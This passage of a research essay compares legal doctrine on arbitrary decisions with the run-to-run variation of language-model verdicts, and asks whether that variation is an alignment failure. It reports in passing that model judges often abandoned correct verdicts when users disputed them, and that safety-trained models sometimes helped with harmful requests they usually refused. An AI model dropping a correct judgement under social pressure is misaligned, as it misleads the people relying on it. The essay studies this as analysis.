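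Agreement was also weaker when the question was closer to a verdict. In another test, on 145 contracts, Arbel and Hoffman asked three models whether the first party should win the dispute and, in a separate session, whether the second party should. The two answers were consistent about 85% of the time. In the rest, the model said that both parties should win or that both should lose.

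## What the law forbids as arbitrary

When courts condemn a decision as arbitrary, it is usually because someone decided by chance, decided without adequate reasons, or treated like cases differently. Inconsistent verdicts are not unlawful in themselves. Judges in the same courthouse often reach different results in similar cases, and most of those decisions stand.

A decision can have one of these faults without the others. An agency that rejects every application without giving reasons is still consistent. When two careful judges write good opinions for opposite sides in matching cases, like cases end differently even though neither judge decides by chance. A judge who tosses a coin in two identical disputes may get heads both times, so the results match although neither was decided on the merits.

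### Deciding by chance

James Shull, a family court judge in Virginia, had to settle a dispute between two parents who each wanted the better part of a divided holiday visitation period. He decided it by tossing a coin twice in the courtroom. He later argued that he had wanted to encourage the parents to reach their own agreement, and that neither had objected.

The Virginia Supreme Court removed Shull, a judge who had tossed a coin to decide a matter before him, from office. Keenan (2007), in *Judicial Inquiry and Review Commission of Virginia v. James Michael Shull*, wrote for the court that tossing a coin suggests judges settle serious matters by "games of chance" instead of applying the law to the evidence.

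Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare language models to Shull because chance plays a part in how both decide hard questions. They describe him as a judge who lost office for resolving a custody case with a coin, but the toss decided only how a holiday would be shared, and his removal also rested on a second case. In that case, he twice directed a woman with a history of mental illness to lower her trousers in court to show a wound, which Keenan called "even more egregious". Shull had also appeared before the disciplinary commission three years earlier over remarks to litigants. The case establishes that a coin toss is misconduct, but not that a toss alone would lead to a judge's removal.

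*Randomization in Adjudication* (Samaha, 2009) describes similar cases from other states. A New York commission barred a judge from office for tossing a coin to choose between jail sentences of 20 and 30 days. A Louisiana judge was sanctioned for appearing to decide guilt by a coin toss, regardless of how the judge actually decided.

The Michigan judge Helen Brown ordered a coin toss to decide whether two children would spend Christmas Eve with their father or their grandparents. She did so only after urging the families to agree and finding their arguments equally compelling. The state's highest court still censured her, so careful thought before the toss was apparently no defence, although she also faced an unrelated charge.

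Samaha considers Brown's choice rational. A judge forbidden to toss a coin still has to break the tie, and might do so with an unspoken preference for grandparents over fathers. Judges may also persuade themselves that a close case is clear, or pretend to the public that it is.

The law has its own rules for breaking ties. If the evidence in a civil case is exactly balanced, the claimant normally loses. If an appeals court divides equally, the lower court's decision stands. Unlike a coin toss, these rules give the same result every time and people can know them in advance, though they can seem just as unrelated to the merits of a particular case.

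Samaha still tentatively defends the ban on coin tosses. Tossing a coin takes no effort, and outsiders can't easily check whether the judge tried to decide the case first, so a careless judge could toss a coin to dispose of any difficult case. Requiring a reasoned answer may make judges work harder to find one.

### The chance that courts accept

The same courts assign judges to cases by lottery. In 2007 the federal trial court for the Southern District of New York had 28 judgeships and more than 17,000 new cases. Its rules required clerks to assign cases at random in public view. Because judges differ in ability and outlook, the lottery also determines who wins some hard cases, as the asylum figures from Miami illustrate.

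Assigning judges by lottery affects who wins, and precedent and appeals reduce that influence but don't remove it. For Samaha, this makes the distinction between choosing a judge and deciding a case too weak to settle the matter. The judge who receives the case does still have to consider the evidence and explain the result, which a party may find more respectful than a coin toss.

Samaha instead defends random assignment for its benefits. First, good judges are scarce and can't hear every case, so a lottery gives each litigant a fair chance of getting one. Second, elected officials appoint judges with different outlooks, and random assignment roughly preserves the mix they chose. Third, random assignment lets researchers study how judges differ.

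Samaha found hardly any rulings that struck down a public decision because officials had deliberately used a lottery. When Minneapolis received more than 2,000 valid applications for 20 firefighter jobs, it drew 800 names at random for further tests, and a state court approved. A man who challenged the 1969 draft lottery for the Vietnam War complained that it was not random enough. In some states, judges may divide jointly owned land into plots of equal value and assign them by lot.

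In most of these examples, people have roughly equal claims to something they can't all have, or to avoiding a burden that only some must bear. The parties to a lawsuit, by contrast, usually disagree about whose claim is better and go to court to find out. Judges have named the coin toss as a limit even where officials have wide discretion. In a 1998 case about clemency for prisoners, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor said courts might step in if, for example, a state official flipped a coin to decide whether to grant it.

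### Deciding without adequate reasons

The federal Administrative Procedure Act requires US courts to set aside agency actions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading case on what this means concerned car safety. In 1977 the government ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or seatbelts that fasten automatically. It expected airbags in 60% of new cars, but by 1981 the manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99%. Owners could easily detach most of those belts permanently. The road safety agency concluded that the rule might bring little benefit and repealed it.

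White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, wrote the Supreme Court's opinion rejecting the repeal. An agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". It normally fails this test if it does any of the following:

- relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider
- ignores an important aspect of the problem
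- gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence
- reaches a result too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of view

If detachable belts didn't work, the obvious alternative was to require airbags, and the agency's mistake was that it never considered this. The carmakers' lawyers offered reasons against an airbag rule in court, but White rejected them because the agency had not relied on them when it made its decision.

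The agency also argued that it was too uncertain whether automatic belts would increase seatbelt use. White accepted that officials often have to decide without conclusive evidence, but held that they can't just declare "substantial uncertainty". They must explain how they got from the evidence to their choice. All nine justices agreed about the airbags, but four thought the agency had adequately explained its decision about the belts.

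Bolinder (2026), who still treats *State Farm* as the governing test, stresses that a court should not interfere with an unwise decision if the agency has explained it and connected it rationally to the statute's purpose. Two agencies could therefore study the same evidence, reach opposite conclusions and both pass the test.

Joel Judulang's case shows that a decision can fail even when officials follow a fixed rule. Judulang moved from the Philippines to the United States at age eight. He took part in a 1988 fight in which another person shot and killed someone, and he later pleaded guilty to voluntary manslaughter. In 2005 the government began proceedings to deport him, and the Board of Immigration Appeals ruled that he could not ask for an exception.

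The Board refused Judulang's request because of a mismatch between two lists in the law, which had nothing to do with his conduct. One list gave grounds for deporting residents and the other for refusing people entry, and each ground covered many crimes. The Board allowed a request only if the ground for deportation covered nearly the same crimes as a ground for refusing entry. Judulang's crime, manslaughter, fell under both his ground for deportation, a "crime of violence", and the closest ground for refusing entry. But the Board didn't count these as a match because "crime of violence" also included a few offences, such as simple assault, that the entry ground left out.

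In *Judulang v. Holder* (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a policy that let certain immigrants seek relief from deportation only if the ground for deporting them matched a ground for refusing entry. Justice Kagan wrote that this comparison was "as extraneous to the merits of the case as a coin flip would be". Officials could also charge the same crime under different grounds, some with a match and some without. Of two people in identical positions, one could therefore be allowed to seek relief and the other not, depending on which official handled the file.

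The government argued that the rule was old and cheap to apply. Kagan answered that tossing a coin would be just as arbitrary the thousandth time as the first, and that if low cost were enough to justify a rule, an agency could decide cases by tossing coins.

The Board's comparison of the two lists would always produce the same answer for the same charge, but Kagan still found it arbitrary because the answer depended on something irrelevant. A language model that always chose option A, whatever the insurance policy said, would have the same fault. Its stability would be 100%, but its answers would depend only on the order of the options.

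### Treating like cases differently

The best-known American objection to unequal treatment comes from the Supreme Court's 1972 decision in *Furman v. Georgia*. William Furman was burgling a house when a resident discovered him. As Furman fled, he tripped and his gun went off, killing the resident. A jury sentenced him to death. The justices overturned the sentence by five votes to four, but the five in the majority could not agree on a single opinion.

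According to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Furman v. Georgia*, juries were sentencing some defendants to death and others to life imprisonment for the same crime. Justice Potter Stewart compared a death sentence under this system to "being struck by lightning". He set aside racial discrimination because he thought nobody had proved it. He objected that the penalty was "so wantonly and so freakishly imposed", with no visible reason why these few people received it.

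Later cases narrowed the principle. In *Gregg v. Georgia* (1976), the Court upheld a new Georgia law that gave juries more guidance. The jury had found two listed aggravating circumstances, one of them that the defendant killed for money and a car, and the justices upheld the sentence by seven votes to two (Teaching American History, *Gregg v. Georgia*).

In *Woodson v. North Carolina*, also in 1976, the Court struck down a law that made the death penalty automatic for first-degree murder. The law would have treated all such murderers alike, but it left no room to consider the individual. The Court thus required juries to have some discretion, which also allows them to sentence similar defendants differently. By 1994 Justice Harry Blackmun had concluded that no set of rules could solve this problem. He wrote in a dissent that "the death penalty experiment has failed" (quoted in Death Penalty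 Information Center, *June 29 Marks 40th Anniversary of Furman v. Georgia*, 2012).

*McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987) also limited what statistics can prove. Warren McCleskey, a Black man whom a Georgia jury had sentenced to death for killing a white police officer, relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases. It found that people who killed white victims were much more likely to be sentenced to death than people who killed Black victims. The Court was willing to assume the study was sound, but it upheld the sentence 5–4 because McCleskey had not shown that anyone discriminated in his case. A court could respond similarly to someone who challenges one of a model's verdicts by citing how its verdicts vary when the same question is repeated.

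In *Beian v. Romania* (2007), a man who had done forced labour during his military service claimed compensation under a Romanian statute. The country's highest court refused him, although it had accepted claims from other people in the same position. The European Court of Human Rights held that this violated his right to a fair trial, because a supreme court is meant to resolve conflicts between lower courts and this one had issued conflicting rulings itself.

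The same court took a more tolerant view in *Nejdet Şahin and Perihan Şahin v. Turkey* (2011), which Nowicki (2011) summarizes in Polish in *Konflikt orzecznictwa sądów administracyjnych i Wojskowego Najwyższego Sądu Administracyjnego*. A military pilot died in a crash in May 2001 while carrying troops taking part in an anti-terrorist operation, and the authorities refused the pilot's parents a special pension. The parents sued in Turkey's military administrative courts and lost, although families of other victims of the crash had won in the ordinary administrative courts.

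Judges at the European Court of Human Rights ask whether the differences in the case law are deep and long-lasting, whether national law provides a way to resolve such conflicts, and whether the courts have used it and it worked. In *Şahin*, the majority found no violation. The Court's *Information Note no. 145* (2011) emphasises that Turkey had two separate court systems, neither above the other, and each could reach a different but reasoned answer to the same question.

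Seven of the seventeen judges dissented. They argued that persistent conflicts between decisions create legal uncertainty and are likely to reduce public confidence in the courts, according to the text reproduced by the legal research service Lexploria. For a parent in the Şahins' position, it made little difference whether the conflict arose within one court or between two.

### A model that splits 14 to 6

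Suppose an official sends the florist's dispute to a model once and adopts its verdict. If the official had sent it 20 times, the wholesaler would have won 14 times and the florist 6, and the model would have given sound reasons every time. The rulings above concern judges, juries and agencies, so they apply to this official only by analogy.

The model's answers are better than Shull's coin toss in one respect, because each one depends on the order form and the phone call. However, Brown had also considered the arguments before the toss, and the Michigan court still condemned it. An official who knows about the split and lets a single run decide is in nearly the same position as Brown. The main difference is that Brown tossed the coin in open court, whereas nobody sees the model's draw. But an official who reads the model's analysis, checks it and reaches an independent decision is in a much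 better position, because the official's own reasons settle the dispute.

A 70-to-30 draw at least favours the party with more support, unlike a fair coin. Samaha calls this a weighted lottery, a compromise between equal chances and a decision on merit. But if the evidence makes the wholesaler's case 70% likely to be right, a civil court rules for the wholesaler rather than giving it a 70% chance of winning.

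The proportional draw is also less accurate. Suppose the model's split matched the chance that each side deserved to win. Always finding for the wholesaler would be right 70% of the time, while drawing the verdict with the same odds would be right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time.

Random assignment of judges makes a better defence. If 14 of a court's 20 judges would find for the wholesaler and 6 for the florist, drawing one judge by lot gives the parties the same chances as one run of the model, and the law accepts such a lottery. But Samaha's three arguments for the lottery are hard to apply to the model. Good judges are scarce, whereas every litigant can have the same model, and running it again costs little. Elected officials chose the mix of judges, but no one chose how often the model would start with the order form and how often with the phone call. Researchers can study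 the model's variation by resampling old cases, without letting the draw decide anyone's dispute.

The requirement of adequate reasons leads to different results for a single decision and the practice of using the model. Under *State Farm*, a court would review the decision the official made and the reasons given for it. Either of the model's analyses might pass, because each addresses the relevant facts and connects them to its result. The court would not normally ask whether another run of the model would have reached the opposite result.

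*Judulang* would be a bigger obstacle for a federal agency that made it a policy to decide applications with one run of such a model. If two applicants had identical files and only one succeeded, the agency could defend each result, but the only explanation for the difference would be the random draw, which has no more to do with an applicant's merits than the mismatch between the two immigration lists did. Nor could the agency justify the policy by the model's low cost. But the Administrative Procedure Act applies only to federal agencies, so it would not cover a judge who used the model, or a company that used it to handle complaints.

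Verdicts that change between runs conflict most directly with the requirement to treat like cases alike. With a 14-to-6 split, two litigants with the same dispute would get different results about 44% of the time. A defender could reply that both had the same chance of winning before the draw. Samaha points out that the demand for equal treatment doesn't by itself determine whether to compare people before a lottery or after it. Equal chances seem fair when people have equal claims to the same thing, but they are a poor substitute for judging who is right.

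The American death penalty cases would still be little help to the losing party in a contract dispute. They rest on the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment, and since *McCleskey* even a defendant facing execution has needed more than evidence of a general pattern. The European cases are closer to the florist's because they concern ordinary civil claims.

Under those cases, much would depend on how courts used the models. If a country's highest court relied on one model that kept giving opposite answers to the same legal question, the conflict would come from a single source, as in *Beian*. If two separate court systems used different models, and each model answered consistently, the situation would look more like *Şahin*. A single pair of conflicting verdicts would probably not be a violation in either situation, because the European Court looks for deep and lasting differences.

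### Why nondeterministic software fits badly with legal rules

A litigant who gets one verdict from the model can't tell that it would have gone the other way in 6 of 20 runs. Cooper's dissertation includes a chapter on this problem, *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code*, which grew out of a 2022 paper with Jonathan Frankle and Christopher De Sa. They argue that legal writing on machine learning focuses on individual outcomes and overall error rates, and so overlooks the range of outcomes the same system could have produced.

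Cooper, Frankle and De Sa challenge a well-known idea in internet law, that "code is law", meaning that software can govern behaviour much as a legal rule does. For example, a program that rejects every form filed after midnight enforces a deadline without any official acting. But the comparison holds only if the program always does the same thing with the same input. A nondeterministic program may accept a form on one run and reject an identical one on the next. They call such code "lawless" because it falls outside the comparison with law, not because it breaks any statute.

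With a rule such as a filing deadline, people know in advance what will follow from given facts. When a model splits 14 to 6, they can predict only the probability of each outcome from those facts. The three recommend that lawyers examine the distribution of possible outcomes as well as the actual one. That would help with the florist's dispute, where each written analysis looks sound and the problem appears only when the runs are compared.

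The argument is strongest for precise rules. Much of the law consists of looser standards, such as whether a restriction on speech is more extensive than necessary, and human judges apply those unpredictably too. A model whose answers vary on such a question differs less from human judges than one whose answers vary on a deadline. But a judge's colleagues and higher courts can ask the judge to justify the choice between two reasonable readings, whereas the model may have made that choice by a random draw before it wrote the reasons.

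### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. These include systems meant to help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to particular facts, and similar systems for settling disputes out of court. Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, do not count as high-risk. According to the Act's introductory text, AI may support judges, but people must make the final decision.

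Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Providers must state their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interacting with people or other systems.

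A system can meet the duty to perform consistently over time and still give different verdicts on the same dispute. Suppose it decides 1,000 disputes a month and has a 70% chance of being right on each. Its monthly accuracy would nearly always fall between 67% and 73%, but the same dispute submitted twice would get opposite verdicts 42% of the time. The duty to be resilient to inconsistencies is a better basis for objecting to that, but the Act doesn't define "inconsistencies" or set a maximum rate of disagreement.

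It is also unclear how far these duties apply when a judge consults an ordinary chatbot, as Newsom did. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intends, and a general chatbot isn't necessarily meant for judging. However, an organisation that changes a general system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A court that adopted a chatbot to propose verdicts might therefore become responsible for its consistency.

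None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems. For systems used in courts, the new date is 2 December 2027.

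## Whether the variation is an alignment failure

An alignment failure is behaviour that departs from the values or rules developers try to train a model to follow. When a model's verdicts on the florist's dispute split 14 to 6, people could interpret this in four ways. They could say that the model has no settled values, or that its values are fine but it applies them unreliably, as a good accountant sometimes adds up a column wrongly. They could say that the case is hard and the split reflects uncertainty that a forced choice hides. Or they could ignore what goes on inside the model and object that two people with the same dispute got different results for no reason.

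Each description may fit only some cases. Knowing how much of a model's error comes from variation helps tell which description fits.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether advanced AI will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by acting without any consistent goal. They divide a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

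Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right answer. Variance measures how widely its answers spread around their own average. For a dispute with two possible verdicts, score each run 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a share $p$ of the runs are right, the split becomes

$$1-p = (1-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

| Runs with the right verdict | Error | Bias² | Variance | Share of error from variance |
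|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 30% |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 70% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 95% |

The model in the top row never varies and is always wrong, so its error is all bias. The models that are right 30% and 70% of the time have the same variance, although one is much better than the other.

Hägele and colleagues call the measure in the last column error-incoherence. For a single question with two possible answers, it equals the share of runs that give the right answer. A high figure therefore means that the model's mistakes, however rare, are inconsistent, not that its answers vary a lot.

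The measure is more useful over many questions. Suppose two models each decide ten disputes and are right 70% of the time. One always gets the same three wrong, so its average error of 0.30 is all bias. The other has a 70% chance of being right on each dispute, so its average error is also 0.30, but 0.09 of that is bias and 0.21 is variance. With the first model, the people in those three disputes always get a wrong decision, while with the second, the people in all ten have a 30% chance of getting one.

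Hägele and colleagues applied a closely related formula to tests with known answers, such as science questions and programming tasks, usually with at least 30 runs per question. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the open Qwen3 family. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Hard questions take more reasoning, but the pattern also appeared when they compared runs on the same question. Longer runs were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were less consistent.

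One group of researchers concluded that the failures of capable models on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They tested models from 2025. On the multiple-choice tests, they also changed the sample questions in the prompt from run to run, so some of what they count as variance comes from the prompt rather than from sampling.

Splitting the error into bias and variance also requires a right answer. A model that finds for the wholesaler in 14 of 20 runs has an error of 0.30 and a squared bias of 0.09 if the law favours the wholesaler, but an error of 0.70 and a squared bias of 0.49 if the law favours the florist. The variance is the same in both cases. When informed people disagree about a dilemma, such as whether to help a dying parent end their life, researchers can measure the variance but have no agreed answer for measuring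 the bias. Hägele and colleagues therefore report only how much the answers varied for open-ended safety questions with no fixed answer.

### When the rule is written down

Safety questions come closer to having right answers, because a developer has decided what the model should do. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent each of 876 harmful requests 20 times to each of four small open models, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or full help. For Llama 3.1 8B, an older model from Meta, the label changed at least once on 32% of the requests.

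That figure combines changes of seed with changes of temperature. With a second grader, Llama's label varied on 5.1% of requests at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1 when only the seed changed. Over all 20 runs, the same grader's figures for the four models ranged from 18% to 28%.

The grader caused some of these changes. For Qwen 2.5 7B, labels varied on 81 requests at temperature 0, but on 9 of those the five responses were identical and only the grader's label differed. The rate also depends on how the labels are defined, since counting partial help as refusal lowered the average for the four models from 24.9% to 11.4%.

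Suppose a model should refuse one of these requests and does so in 18 of 20 runs. Its error is 0.10, of which 0.01 is bias and 0.09 is variance. The model nearly always does what its developer wanted, which fits the description of an unreliable model with sound values. Hägele and colleagues found a similar pattern in a toy experiment, where they trained models of different sizes to imitate, step by step, a procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias fell much faster than variance as the models grew. The researchers take this to mean that larger models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily over many steps.

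But a failure of reliability can still be an alignment failure. In the two runs where the model helped, it did what its developer had meant it not to do, and the 18 refusals don't undo any harm that followed. Although the distinction between values and reliability doesn't excuse the failure, it is useful for predicting the next one and choosing a remedy.

Larger models also change their verdicts when applying written criteria. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine leading models as judges on 14 tasks. In most tasks, the model decided whether a text was harmful or toxic. In others, it decided whether a machine had written a passage or whether an answer to a political question was evasive. The researchers repeated the question exactly, added a meaningless string of characters to the instructions, or swapped the order of two opposing arguments. On average across these three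 tests, each model changed between 2% and 9% of its verdicts. With exact repetition alone, the rate ranged from 1.1% for Claude 4.6 Opus to 11.7% for Grok-4.1 Reasoning.

The researchers chose mostly borderline items, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for everyday content. They also describe the rate in two ways. Their worked example uses the share of repeated answers that differ from the first, while a table caption refers to any change in ten repeats, which can give a rate up to ten times as high.

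*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) reports a different kind of inconsistency, in which a model's verdict can depend on whether it is given a rule alone or with others. In one case, a parent asks an AI model whether melatonin, a sleep aid, is safe for a 10-year-old. The model replies that it is generally safe and suggests trying it for a few weeks, without encouraging the parent to consult a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged this reply against a rule that forbids regulated advice, such as medical advice. It found a violation when given only that rule, but no violations when given the rule as one of 57 from the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models.

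The two verdicts contradict each other, so at least one appears to be wrong, which is a problem even if we don't know which. In the melatonin case, Haiku mentioned a possible "minor concern" about a missing disclaimer and moved on without appealing to any other rule, which looks more like an oversight than an interpretation. A change of verdict could be defended on the grounds that lawyers also read a rule in light of the rules around it. That defence has some force in another case, where a reply urges a slightly drunk passenger to take the wheel from a much drunker driver. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, treated the reply as encouragement to break the law when it considered one rule, and as encouragement of safer behaviour when it considered all 57.

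Liao and colleagues report that the judges almost always erred towards leniency when they saw more rules, and that every model they tested became more inconsistent as the set of rules grew. This leniency is a bias, so running the same judge again with all 57 rules would tend to reproduce it. This matters for training because developers often grade a model's behaviour one rule at a time and then expect the model to follow all the rules together.

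Longer instructions can also make a judge stricter. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 ways of setting up a judge and found that more detailed prompts lowered the leniency rate, from 81.3% with the basic prompt to 52.4% with a long one, although accuracy was similar. One explanation that fits both studies is that extra detail about one standard draws attention to it, while extra rules divide attention between them.

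### Whether the model has settled values

Variation in a model's verdicts is weak evidence that it has no settled values, because people with settled values can also choose differently when those values conflict. Someone who cares about honesty and kindness may tell a friend the truth about a bad haircut one day and spare their feelings the next.

Variation on easy cases would be better evidence of an alignment failure. Larsen's results suggest that a model's answers can be stable on some subjects and vary on others. Requests about self-harm had an average stability of 0.99, and none fell below 0.8. Requests for copyrighted material averaged 0.57, and 89% of them fell below 0.8. There were only 15 requests about self-harm, and Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, so these figures are rough. But a model with no settled tendencies would not show such a large gap. Larsen suggests that safety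 training gives clear guidance on self-harm, while models are uncertain whether reproducing copyrighted text counts as harm.

One example from Hägele and colleagues suggests the opposite. Claude Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every run when they asked it an open-ended question about being disconnected. A model with a firm view should presumably repeat it. However, their numerical measure for such questions compares the text of the answers, so two answers that take the same position for different reasons would count as variation. Sorting the answers by position would be more informative.

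A steady verdict does not show that a model holds the value behind it. The model judges in *Jagged Judges* changed their verdicts far more often when someone disputed them than when the question was repeated. Under dispute, they reversed between 25% and 71% of the time, depending on the model, and most of those changes moved away from the correct label. Claude 4.6 Opus changed the fewest verdicts under trivial changes such as repetition, but it reversed 44% of the time under sustained disagreement. A test that only repeated the question would have made its verdicts look much firmer than they were.

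A model can also reach the right verdict without relying on the rule that is supposed to justify it. *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026) tested five models on whether conduct complied with regulations in 20 fields. Many correct verdicts stayed the same when the researchers deleted the rule, replaced it or reversed its meaning. One explanation is that some cases can be judged without the rule. A model could condemn dumping poison in a river, for example, without seeing any environmental regulation. When the researchers tested cases in which the rule determined the outcome, the models responded to a changed rule much more often. A correct, stable verdict is therefore poor evidence that a model followed the rule, though the result doesn't show that models ignore rules.

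It is therefore hard to tell from counts of verdicts whether models have settled values. In Katz and Zamir's experiments, models' decisions varied little but switched between law and fairness depending on the prompt. The models may have had no values of their own on the question, or they may have had a firm disposition to follow instructions. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to know what stays the same when the instructions, wording and case all change.

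### Honest uncertainty

If variation reflects real doubt, it should appear mainly in cases that are hard to decide. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) require this of models that judge the safety of AI agents. In their view, a trustworthy judge should give the same verdict when its instructions are only reworded, and respond when they become deliberately stricter or more lenient. Any remaining instability should occur mainly in ambiguous cases. By this standard, it counts in the models' favour that they are more uncertain about morally ambiguous scenarios than about obvious ones.

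*Jagged Judges* provides further evidence that ambiguity explains part of the variation. When challenged, each model tended to change its verdict more often on items where the nine models had disagreed at the start. The correlation had an average strength of 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect relationship. The models also changed their verdicts more often on items that had divided human labellers. In a safety dataset that recorded whether its labellers had all agreed, the models changed 37.0% of their yes-or-no verdicts on divided items under one type of challenge, compared with 26.6% on the others. The second figure is too high for ambiguity to explain all of the variation.

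Larsen also offers as evidence that, within each model, requests that received full help more often had less stable responses. This evidence is weaker than it looks. Because the models refused most requests, the correlation is nearly an arithmetic consequence and would appear whether or not the requests that got help were ambiguous. A request that a model refuses in every run has a stability of 100%, while one it helps with in 3 of 20 runs can have a stability of at most 85%.

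Sometimes the rule itself is unclear. *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment in which a panel of five models interpreted an adapted version of the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models and applied its rules to 5,000 real conversations. For 20 of the 56 rules, the models disagreed in more than half of the scenarios. If a single dissenter counts as disagreement, each model would need only about a 13% chance of departing from the usual reading to produce that result. Even so, the finding makes it harder to blame the model for every inconsistency, because when reasonable readers can't agree on what a rule requires, the developer hasn't fully specified how the model should behave.

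The claim that the uncertainty is honest is the weaker part of this view. An honest adviser who is 60% sure says so, but a user who asks a model once gets a single verdict, perhaps with a confident argument, and no sign of the doubt. *Jagged Judges* also cites earlier work in which models took strong positions on questions with no consensus answer.

Forced choice only partly explains why models' answers hide their doubt, because a model that can express doubt may not do so consistently. In their multiple-choice tests, Hägele and colleagues asked the leading models to state how probable each answer was, so the models could have expressed uncertainty directly. Variance still made up a larger share of the error when the reasoning was longer. In Suzuki's test, Claude Opus 5.5 could answer "cannot determine", but it did so in only some runs of the same prompt.

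The verdict distribution isn't a good measure of justified doubt either, partly because it changes with the temperature. According to earlier research cited in *Jagged Judges*, how often a model repeats an answer tends to overstate how likely the answer is to be right. A split of 14 to 6 shows that the verdict could have gone the other way, but not that the wholesaler's case has a 70% chance of being correct.

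### Different results for people in the same position

The objection that this variation treats people unequally doesn't depend on what a model values or how certain it is. If two people submit the same dispute and only one wins, nothing about them or their cases explains the difference. The law condemns this only in some circumstances, and philosophers disagree about when it wrongs anyone.

In 2022, the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman argued that a single arbitrary decision by a private lender or employer need not wrong the person it affects. Suppose a profit-seeking lender uses a poor screening program that turns away reliable borrowers. The decisions are arbitrary because they don't serve the lender's purpose. But on Creel and Hellman's view, a rejected borrower has no right to demand that the lender pursue profit more efficiently.

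They accept that other rights can make such a decision wrong. An employer who rejects an applicant because of race wrongs that applicant, even if race predicts something the employer cares about. The wrong is discrimination, whether or not the decision is arbitrary. An employer who announces criteria and then ignores them may also wrong applicants who relied on the announcement.

Creel and Hellman treat the demand for equal treatment similarly. It could mean that a decision-maker should apply its rule consistently, which they think algorithms will normally do because the same input produces the same output. It could also mean that the rule should give the same result to people who are equally suitable. If it doesn't, they say, the complaint is again that the tool serves its owner's purpose badly.

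Their first answer doesn't apply to language models, which can return different verdicts on identical input. Creel and Hellman also consider algorithms with some randomness, and point out that people often regard lotteries as fair. A lender who thought a lottery was the fairest way to allocate loans would have a reason to use one. But an official who sends a dispute to a chatbot usually hasn't chosen a lottery, and may not know that the verdict is partly random.

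Their argument also has less force in court. A lender may choose its own goals, but a judge owes the parties a decision based on the law and the evidence, and their right to such a decision makes arbitrariness matter. The complaint about unequal treatment is therefore strong when a model decides a lawsuit or a claim to public benefits. It is much weaker when two people ask a chatbot who was wrong in a quarrel, because while both may deserve good advice, neither has an obvious right to the same advice as the other.

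Creel and Hellman are more worried about what happens when one system decides everywhere. Suppose ten out of 1,000 applicants are qualified for a job. One program identifies all ten except Juan, and another identifies all ten except Alice. Each makes one mistake in 1,000, so they are equally accurate. If every employer uses the first program, Juan can't get a job anywhere, and for no good reason, because the program is arbitrary. Creel and Hellman suggest picking a program at random for each decision, from a group that all perform well, so that the same person isn't rejected every time.

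Research on predictive multiplicity, in which equally accurate models disagree, supports the concern about Juan but gives more weight to the single decision. In *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) trained programs to predict students' performance, changing only the random seed. The programs had similar accuracy and mostly agreed about individual students. Long and colleagues then adjusted each program, which made its error rates more equal between groups and reduced accuracy only slightly. But for 20% of the students, the prediction now varied with the seed about as randomly as a coin toss.

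Long and colleagues also proved that equal accuracy across groups does little to limit this kind of disagreement. If 20 programs are each wrong about 5% of the people in every group, and no two are wrong about the same person, they are equally accurate for every group but give conflicting predictions about everyone. They conclude that developers should measure arbitrariness alongside accuracy and fairness. Creel and Hellman could reply that a school gains nothing by choosing one of these programs over another, so the choice doesn't violate any duty to be efficient. That reply is less convincing if the school owes each student a decision based on the student's own record.

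The seed in that experiment affected training, so once a school had chosen a program, that program would give a particular student the same prediction every time. A language model also samples a new answer each time someone asks a question, which can help people in Juan's position. If a model wrongly rejects an applicant in half of its runs, the chance that ten employers running it separately all reject that person is about 0.1%. If it wrongly rejects the applicant in 95% of runs, the chance is about 60%, so ordinary sampling offers little protection against a strong bias.

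In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) review 80 papers on such disagreement and describe it as "not inherently bad". They distinguish arbitrariness that nobody controls from deliberate randomness, which can stop many institutions from excluding the same people. They also warn that conflicting predictions can do harm in medical and legal decisions. The variation in a chatbot's verdicts is mostly uncontrolled. Nobody checked that each possible line of reasoning was good enough to decide a case, whereas Creel and Hellman propose choosing at random only among programs that have passed a test.

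Spreading errors also helps less in court. A loan applicant can try ten lenders, but a litigant usually has one dispute in one court. Random variation would spread the errors over more litigants without giving any of them another chance.

### When consistency makes things worse

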